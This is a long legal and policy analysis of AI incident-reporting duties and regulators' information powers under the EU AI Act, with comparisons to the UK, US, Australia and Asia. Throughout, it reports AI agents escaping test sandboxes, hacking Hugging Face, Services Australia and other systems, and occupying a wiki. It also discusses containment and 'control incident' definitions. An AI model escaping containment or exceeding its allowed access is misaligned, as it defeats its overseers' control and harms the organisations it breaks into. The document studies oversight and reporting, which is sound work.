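The Code's deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The five-day deadline is the most important addition, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity. The Code would call for a report if a company stole a rival's weights, even if no one was killed and no property was damaged.

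The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role. It must also describe what the company has done and what it recommends the authorities do. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguard that failed. They should also describe related patterns, such as near misses. California's much shorter form would give officials far less information. Companies must keep the records for at least five years. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

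Signatories must also monitor their models after release. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and tracking of code repositories and social media as ways to do this. Signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available to them. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings in good faith.

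The AI Office receives some of this information on a schedule. A signatory sends it a safety report before releasing a model and, for its most capable models, normally an updated report at least every six months. A near miss that reveals a systemic risk does not by itself require an incident report, but the signatory must review its safety framework. If it changes the framework, it must send the AI Office the new version within five business days.

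### A hospital death under both duties

Suppose a software company starts selling a triage system to Belgian hospitals in September 2028. Patients type in their symptoms, and the system suggests how urgent each case is. It uses a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which the company rents from the model's developer. On October 2 the system ranks a man with an unusual heart attack as non-urgent. A nurse accepts the ranking, and the man dies that evening. Assume for now that the software is not a medical device.

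| Date | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| October 4, 2028 | The hospital reviews the case and sees the part the ranking played | It must tell the software company immediately, and the authority too |
| October 6 | The hospital's message reaches the software company | |
| October 9 | The company repeats the case on a copy of the system and gets the same ranking | It suspects a causal link, so its report is due immediately |
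| October 11 | The company tells the model's developer | The Code's ten days begin |
| October 14 | | Last day for the software company's report if the hospital's knowledge counts; otherwise October 16 |
| October 16 | | The authority must have taken appropriate measures if the report arrived on October 9 |
| October 21 | The developer sends its first report to the AI Office | Last day for doing so |
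| November 18 | The developer sends an update | Last day, since the case is still open |
| November 30 | The developer corrects the model and resolves the incident | The 60 days begin |
| January 29, 2029 | | Last day for the developer's final report |

The report to the Belgian authority would describe how the software company had set up the system and how the nurse used it. The report to the AI Office would contain more about the model, which triage software in other countries might also use. Because the Belgian authority must also notify the Commission, officials could notice if the developer did not report the incident, a check on developers that has no equivalent in California.

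The software company and the developer may well disagree about the cause. If the company had instructed the model to treat only a fixed list of symptoms as urgent, the developer could say that its model had followed instructions. Neither company has to settle this before reporting, but the developer has to report only if it knows about the death and suspects that its model contributed. Article 73 does not require the software company to tell the developer, and the Code only asks signatories to make it easy to report incidents to them.

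Software that assesses an individual patient's symptoms will often count as a medical device. In that case, the software company would report the death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That law also allows ten days from when the manufacturer itself becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline would be October 16. The company would owe a report under Article 73 only if the incident also infringed fundamental rights, for instance because the system regularly ranked patients from one ethnic group as less urgent. The developer's duty to the AI Office would stay the same.

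If the man had died in November 2026 instead, Article 73 would not have applied. The model's developer would still have had to report the death to the AI Office under Article 55. The hospital's software supplier, though much more directly involved in the death, would have had no duty to report it under the Act.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, by Foo, reports that officials said on July 31, 2026 that both companies had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew. The Hugging Face breach fits easily under the Code as a cyberattack involving a model. OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test by July 21, so its first report was due by July 26 at the latest. According to the officials, OpenAI gave at least informal notice in time.

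Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 past evaluation runs, apparently because of the OpenAI case. The Code's deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so Anthropic could not have missed it before the search. The Code's post-release monitoring focuses on models in use, and it is much less clear that it obliges a company to search its old test logs.

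OpenAI's other incidents show how much the reporting duty depends on companies recognising what they must report. In May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report that the AI Act required. The duty was already in force in May, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

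That spring OpenAI's agents also occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, some of them messages to one another. The Commission later said OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode does not fit cleanly into the Code's categories for security breaches or serious harm. Nobody died, and the damage to the abandoned website was small. OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended), whereas it handled the Hugging Face episode as a security incident.

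Officials would want to hear about an event this unusual, and Fortune (2026) reports that the EU AI Act may have required OpenAI to disclose it. Whether it did depends on how the agents used the site. If they broke into it, the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches could apply. If they only used a page that anyone could edit, it is hard to identify the harm that Article 3(49) requires.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

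Several of these incidents happened during tests, and some involved models that customers could not use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore asks whether the Act applies to them.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who gave Euronews the Commission's position: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and counted the Hugging Face breach as such a case. Euronews noted that the platform operates globally and that the breach also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

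Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. The Act's text gives this view considerable support. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. The Act's introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the rules should not apply to product-oriented testing before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a strict reading, OpenAI's unreleased model was not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so it could not have been one with systemic risk.

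The Commission can point to other passages. Under Recital 115, in the same introductory text, providers are to report any serious incident caused by "the development or use" of a model with systemic risk. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the training-compute threshold, which can happen well before release. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This claim is broader than the unnamed official's and hard to reconcile with it. If the duties apply throughout training, they should be enforceable without an escape, and if they don't, it isn't obvious why an escape would create them.

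The Act's exclusion for testing does not apply to tests in real-world conditions. This exception is meant for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside. To rely on the exception, the Commission would need a court to treat an accidental escape as a real-world test.

A simpler argument applies to the Hugging Face case, where, as Arnold and Llerena note, the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The exclusion covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it would not cover further tests of a model already on sale in the EU. OpenAI would therefore owe a report for GPT-5.6 Sol's part even if Scannell is right about the unreleased model. The Commission would have a much harder case if an incident involved only unreleased models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident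 Reporting*, likewise conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes, under certain conditions, but provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer whose engineers use an unreleased model to write code for its public chatbot would have trouble calling that use testing, and the model is contributing to a product on the EU market.

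Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that lawyers have no clear consensus on how the Act applies to models in testing. He attributes this to the Act's origin as product legislation, which starts from the moment a product goes on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested checking whether companies follow the Code of Practice. That might avoid some of the dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic, since the Code commits signatories to track serious incidents over a model's entire lifecycle. The two companies could still reply that a voluntary code can't extend the law, and Meta never signed it.

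The Commission's view would also be awkward to apply in the first days after an escape, because a company would have to work out whether the effects had reached the EU before it knew whether it owed a report. If an agent broke into a small American firm with no European customers, the official's reasoning would seem to require no report, even though containment would have failed in the same way. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's own expert advisers were concerned that many incidents may be going unreported.

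The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions after it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, but as of mid-October it had found no breach of the Act. According to Punto Informatico, the Commission's broad reading of the Act could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies. Until a court rules, a developer has a respectable legal argument for not reporting an escape from testing, but reporting it avoids the risk of a fine.

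## The European Commission's formal requests for information

An incident report under the AI Act contains what the company thinks the Act requires. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand more. Acting through the AI Office, it can require documents and answers from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, ask for changes and impose fines. By early December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic at least twice and was reportedly close to opening formal proceedings against both.

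### What providers must notify and document

Kwon and Casper point out that officials cannot ask about a model they do not know exists. Article 52 of the Act reduces this problem by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that the model will meet it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the duty as arising when providers know they are developing such a model, so the notice may come months before release. A provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk without a notice, but it has to find out about the model first.

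Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and must include the architecture, number of parameters, training compute and sources of the training data. For a model with systemic risk, it must also describe the evaluation methods and any adversarial testing. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

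A company that receives a request for these papers therefore can't reply that it needs months to write them, except for older models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, providers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. A provider that has no file yet for such a model may not be in breach.

### What an Article 91 request can cover

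Article 91 lets the Commission ask for this documentation and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

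The additional information the Commission can request matters more for safety than the standard documentation. For example, the Commission could ask for the full records of one cyber evaluation if they would help show whether the company had assessed the risk properly. A general question about how far a developer has automated its own research would be harder to justify, unless the answer was relevant to systemic risk. BIS faced a similar limit under section 705, because its questions had to serve national defence.

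The grounds for requesting information are slightly wider when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, asks for it. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, which includes warning the AI Office about systemic risks.

The Act sets no standard deadline for replies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure and took effect on August 10, requires the Commission to consider the circumstances and the company's right to be heard when setting a deadline. The Commission can extend a deadline if the company asks before it expires and gives reasons, but it must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

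The Commission treats a document that a company files as received only on the day it acknowledges receipt, and it treats a file that will not open or that contains malware as never received. This could cause problems after a hacking incident, when the best evidence may include malicious code written by an AI agent. The company would have to describe the code or agree with the Commission on another way to submit it.

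### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in the last week of August 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he may well have seen the letters. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. August 29 was a Saturday, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* says she posted that weekend.

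The questions came in two sets, one on safety and one on copyright. The safety set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model, including how they protected the physical infrastructure. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored the use of models after release. In October she told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

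The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It is easy to check whether a summary exists, but judging whether a laboratory's containment is good enough takes technical staff and probably several more rounds of questions.

Press reports often said that the requests as a whole went to 30 companies, and Arab48 gave that figure for the safety questions. Euractiv and Mondaq both give it for the copyright questions, so the number of companies that had to answer on safety is unknown. Mätzler gives a slightly different account, describing a request to providers in general, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk.

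The Commission did not name the recipients at first. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman told the news service MLex they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

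Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission sent the request for information to only some providers because officials had been in close dialogue with the others for months. This is consistent with the Commission's published policy, which calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission said in its guidelines that it would place more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice, and that other providers should expect more requests and more detailed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, but both still received formal requests. The incidents of the summer probably explain those requests better than anything in the Code.

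The Commission also has a stronger basis for putting its safety questions to signatories. Virkkunen has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside testers; the commitment to give them access comes from the Code. Meta, which has not signed, could argue that testing its models internally satisfies the law.

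### Whether a company must answer a "simple request"

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some EU procedures, a company may ignore a simple request but must answer truthfully if it replies. The title therefore raised the question of whether the companies had to reply.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the provider "shall supply the information requested". The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request among the grounds for a fine. Neither article distinguishes simple requests from other kinds.

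Article 75a, which the Omnibus added in July 2026, provides for requests that companies may decline to answer. It covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also made the underlying model. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office can ask about such a system by simple request or by decision, and must tell the company that answering a simple request is voluntary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes this exemption as part of a compromise text that the 27 member states' governments drew up. The Omnibus did not add the same exemption to Article 91.

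| | General-purpose model, Article 91 | AI system, simple request under Article 75a | AI system, request by decision under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answers that can lead to a fine | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million |

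Published commentary also differs on the size of the fine. Christoph gives the lower maximum for companies that refuse an Article 91 request, but Article 101 sets the same, higher maximum for refusing information, denying access to a model, ignoring requested measures and breaking the Act's other rules. Mondaq's commentary assigns the two sets of figures correctly.

A company that ignored the August letter would still have had some defence against a fine. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn companies about fines for bad answers, but does not mention a warning about fines for not answering. A fine also requires intent or negligence, and a company could argue that it had reasonably taken the word "simple" to mean optional. The Commission seems to have allowed for this. According to Euractiv, it can respond to silence with a new request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.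 Companies therefore have a duty to answer the first letter, but a fine is much more likely if they also ignore the second.

Companies should look at the legal basis stated in each letter rather than its title. OpenAI could receive a question about ChatGPT under Article 75a and a nearly identical one about the underlying model under Article 91. If the ChatGPT question was a simple request, OpenAI could ignore it, but it would have to answer the question about the model. The issue did not arise in August because every company replied.

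### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their incidents. Virkkunen announced this to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon three days later. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

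She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that other companies had also had incidents. She named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions.

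Accounts of what happened between August and November differ slightly. Constantin relays a Euronews report that the formal requests following the companies' voluntary disclosures had gone out by mid-October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the questions about the incidents to October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company. The simplest explanation is that these were the general questions of August and the specific ones of November, and that Bloomberg's sources were wrong by a few weeks, though the Commission may have sent a separate letter in October. Only KultureGeek dates the replies, to November 24. If that date is right, the companies answered in 18 days, well under the 45 days that the FTC allowed in its chatbot study.

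The question about the number of incidents may be the most useful, because a company might have to search its records to answer it. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching old test logs, and the Code may not have required that search. But a company that answers a formal request without checking its records may be negligently giving an incomplete answer. The Act does not specify how thorough a search must be, however, and officials who have never seen the logs would struggle to prove that something was missing.

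Article 91 applies only to the provider of the model, which limits what the Commission can learn about how an incident began. KultureGeek reports that Claude reached the real internet because of a faulty configuration at Irregular, the outside firm helping Anthropic with the tests. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to question Irregular and would have to rely on what Anthropic knows or can find out from it. The FTC, by contrast, included METR in its inquiry.

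The request power avoids part of the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so they are providers even if the Act does not cover their unreleased models, and the Commission can ask how they assess and contain risk. A company might still object that the Commission does not need details about an unreleased model to judge whether the company's released models comply. According to Bloomberg, the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. If they had, that would help its argument that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the European market.

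### Evaluating the model itself

Even a detailed written answer is the company's own description of its model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model directly if the information it requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

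Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a decision can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can let evaluators inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees may use. The decision must specify the technical means and a time limit. It may also set minimum speeds, so a company cannot slow the work by offering a connection that handles a few questions an hour.

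The provider also has to ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. This is important for tests of hacking ability, because evaluators given only the public chatbot, with filters that refuse cyberattack requests, would learn how well the filters worked but little about what the model could do without them.

The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the company could see which tasks they were testing and fix the weaknesses they revealed before the final report. Without these logs, however, the company would have no record of its own of what outsiders did with its most valuable asset. To address this, the regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols and maintain confidentiality throughout their appointment.

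When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Many of the people and organizations with the most experience testing frontier models, including METR, gained it by working with developers, so the Commission may often have to weigh experience against independence. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but a provider can submit objections.

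Article 75a lets Commission officials overseeing AI systems enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. Article 92, which provides for access to models, does not mention visits to premises. Officials could therefore inspect a chatbot company's Dublin office but not the computers in the United States on which its agents escaped.

### Measures, hearings and fines

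Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Before asking for any measure, it may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by changing their conduct without any finding that they broke the law.

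An evaluation might take months, so the implementing regulation contains a faster option for urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission makes an initial finding that a provider has broken the Act, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The legal basis for this power is open to question, because the regulation relies on a provision of Article 101 that authorises detailed arrangements for fining proceedings, and Article 101 does not mention interim measures. A company whose launch the Commission had blocked would have reason to raise this in court.

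The Commission can ask questions or evaluate a model without opening proceedings, which are a step towards a fine. If it still believes after its investigation that a fine is justified, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes, and it can ask for access to the file. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if that decision relied on false or incomplete information.

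In setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments in a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Regulators such as the FTC and Ofcom can add daily penalties when a company does not answer. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in explaining how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. On that reading, a company that stalled for six months would pay once, though the delay should make the fine larger.

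The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of its end if the conduct continued. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, which makes it hard for a company to avoid a fine by answering slowly. The maximum is ten years, plus any time during which a decision is before the Court.

### The cases in December 2026

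On December 4 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. At that point there was no public record of an evaluation, a requested measure or a fine.

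According to the same sources, the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be a different charge from failing to report an incident on time, and the Commission would still have to show that the Act's exemption for research and testing does not apply. Timing is also a problem, because the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, before the Commission gained its power to fine. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation expressly settles whether the Commission can fine conduct that ended before then. The Commission could argue that the poor risk assessment continued into August and invoke the rule on continuing conduct.

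Both companies replied after the Commission's power to fine had begun, so their replies do not raise the same timing problem. If either company left out an incident it should have known about, the Commission could pursue it for an incomplete answer, which would be simpler than proving that the Act covered the original test.

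## Other governments, from voluntary disclosure to binding duties

A company that sends the European Commission an incomplete answer risks a fine. In the UK, a developer can legally refuse to let the government test its AI, while in China a developer that refuses can lose the right to offer its service. Most other governments fall between the UK and China. The United States and Australia were reconsidering their positions in late 2026, after AI agents had accessed government websites without permission.

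### Access by consent in the United Kingdom

The UK relies on the AI Security Institute, a research body in its science and technology department that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The government founded it in November 2023 without statutory authority, so it cannot require developers to provide models or information. Developers let it test some models before release. In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart published their findings on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum with the UK government was not legally binding.

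This arrangement lets officials work with the model itself, which most reporting laws do not. The institute's staff can try an attack that the developer never thought of, whereas California's officials receive a summary of what the developer chose to examine. But the developer decides which version the testers see, whether to cooperate next time, and when access begins, so it can leave the institute only a few days to test before launch.

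Developers cooperate partly because the UK institute offers them expert testing on subjects such as biological weapons, about which government scientists may know more than the developers' own staff. The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), which puts the equivalent US centre's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth as much. A company has much less to gain from the testing if it already suspects a bad result.

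A British company that refuses to share safety information loses only some goodwill. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge because it had been slow to publish details of its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no law allowed anyone to take the matter further. Ofcom's information notices do not solve this problem, because they must serve its online safety functions. In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but in the autumn of 2026 the AI Security Institute still depended on companies' consent.

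### The White House demand of October 2026

The US government also tests models by agreement. In May 2026 developers agreed to evaluations before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House was also preparing a framework for early access to new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that this framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models caused before release. The White House planned to keep the text private, and companies that had seen a draft were working largely from memory.

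On October 4 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton would run it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Five days later Anthropic told the force about incidents it had found in late September, including the visa applications. The force replied in a public statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement in full.

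The statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order as its legal basis. It cites the government's responsibility to protect its systems and the public, and a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories. That memorandum is presumably the voluntary accord that six companies signed in late September. According to CBS News, the companies promised in the one-page text to carry out internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, and to meet regularly on standards. None of these is a promise to report incidents to the government, so the force seems to have demanded more than the companies had agreed to, even informally.

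The statement also lacks most of what a reporting duty needs to work. It does not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or specify how soon "immediately" is. Curi and colleagues point out that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. A company would not have broken any law by ignoring it.

A company that refused might still have regretted it. Ferguson's FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI its demands for documents five days after the statement, although it had opened its inquiry months earlier. Michael has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, and section 705 of the Defense Production Act would let the Commerce Department compel answers if they had a clear enough link to national defence. The force cited none of these powers, so its demand is best understood as a request from officials who can cause a company trouble in other ways. Such a request may well be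 enough to persuade a developer about to sell shares to the public, but it is much less effective with a company that has little to lose.

At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the force asked Michael to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. The force's recommendations to the president are due within 120 days (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which points to February 2027. MeriTalk reported that Clayton told an interviewer on October 17 that a comprehensive reporting process was a central priority and that developers were responsible for what their products did. He also described mandatory reporting as something the force was considering, although the force had called reporting "not optional" eight days earlier.

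Later commitments mostly concerned how companies check themselves. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee overseeing those teams was to meet by January 31, 2027. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that the force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that disclose critical incidents. If that is right, the administration gave companies a reason to report because it had no penalty for not reporting.

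### What the federal practices ask companies to report

The technical agencies published more precise guidance on October 16, 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, by NIST (the federal standards body), NSA (the electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), contains ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to telling the public what went wrong.

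Its main contribution is to define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes a significant action that breaches the limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The action counts whether it happens in development, evaluation or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside. The Hugging Face breach would have met this definition once the agents left their test environment. Nobody would have had to establish that the agents had deceived OpenAI or that catastrophic risk had risen, the two conditions that made California's law hard to apply.

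The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If engineers discovered that a supposedly sealed test environment had been connected to the internet for a week, but that no agent had used the connection, that would probably be a near miss. It would not count as an incident of any kind under the state laws.

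The definition still leaves room for dispute. "Significant" has no fixed meaning, and the agencies leave severity scores to future work and ask each company to set its own, so two laboratories could treat the same event differently. The definition excludes actions that an attacker induced, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, because it counts them as instructed. An executive at the security firm Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also objects that the practices address laboratories and perhaps deployers, but not the organisations that agents break into. His firm sells security services, but the point about victims is fair. The definition does cover exploiting a weakness that a human introduced by mistake, so a developer could not escape it by blaming a badly configured test, which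 is mainly what Anthropic blamed for its incidents.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should first meet any legal reporting duties it has. It should then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the centres for advanced AI at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. It should also warn everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff.

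The practices on evidence may matter more to governments than the voluntary reports. These practices call for companies to preserve model weights, intermediate versions, logs that nobody can alter, and records of actions that safeguards blocked. An agency with compulsory powers could later demand this material if the company had kept it.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring all ten practices. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark that courts could use in lawsuits to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably. The quality of voluntary reporting will also depend on who reads the reports. According to the Associated Press, the NIST centre had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company might therefore hesitate to report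 an embarrassing near miss to the centre.

### Australia learns three months late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare and Medicare payments, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. TechRadar puts the gap between the breach and the notice at 84 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the effect on privacy was minor and the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data.

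Those 84 days consist of two delays. From June until some point in August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so no reporting deadline could have produced a notice. After the company found out, the government waited about two to six more weeks. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have removed most of this second delay. To hear about such events promptly, a government would have to require monitoring of test runs as well as reporting.

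Existing breach laws did not help much because they place the duty to report on the victim. Australia's privacy law, for example, requires an organisation that holds personal data to notify people of a serious breach. Services Australia might have had such a duty if the agent had taken personal data, but it would have had to discover the intrusion itself.

The government ordered an urgent review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider requiring companies to notify the authorities of AI security incidents within specified times. This could cover misbehaviour by models as well as cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. Accepting the recommendation committed the government to examining a reporting duty, not to enacting one.

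It will also consider six obligations for AI companies:

- maintaining safety controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model
- identifying and managing serious risks
- notifying the government promptly of incidents
- allowing independent assessments of models
- publishing safety frameworks
- responding to changes in standards and rules

Because the wording covers every stage of development, it would avoid the EU's argument over models still in testing. Albanese said Australia would create a new AI safety regulator and that work on the recommendations had begun.

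The review also recommends that officials consider criminal penalties for gross non-compliance and a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that neglected reasonable precautions before its model did damage. If Australia adopts both this offence and the reporting duty, a company's incident report might be the first evidence against it. The drafters will have to decide how prosecutors may use such reports, or companies will write them as defensively as they can.

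### Statutes in Japan, South Korea and China

Three Asian governments already have laws that let them question AI companies. The laws differ most in what happens to a company that does not answer.

| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
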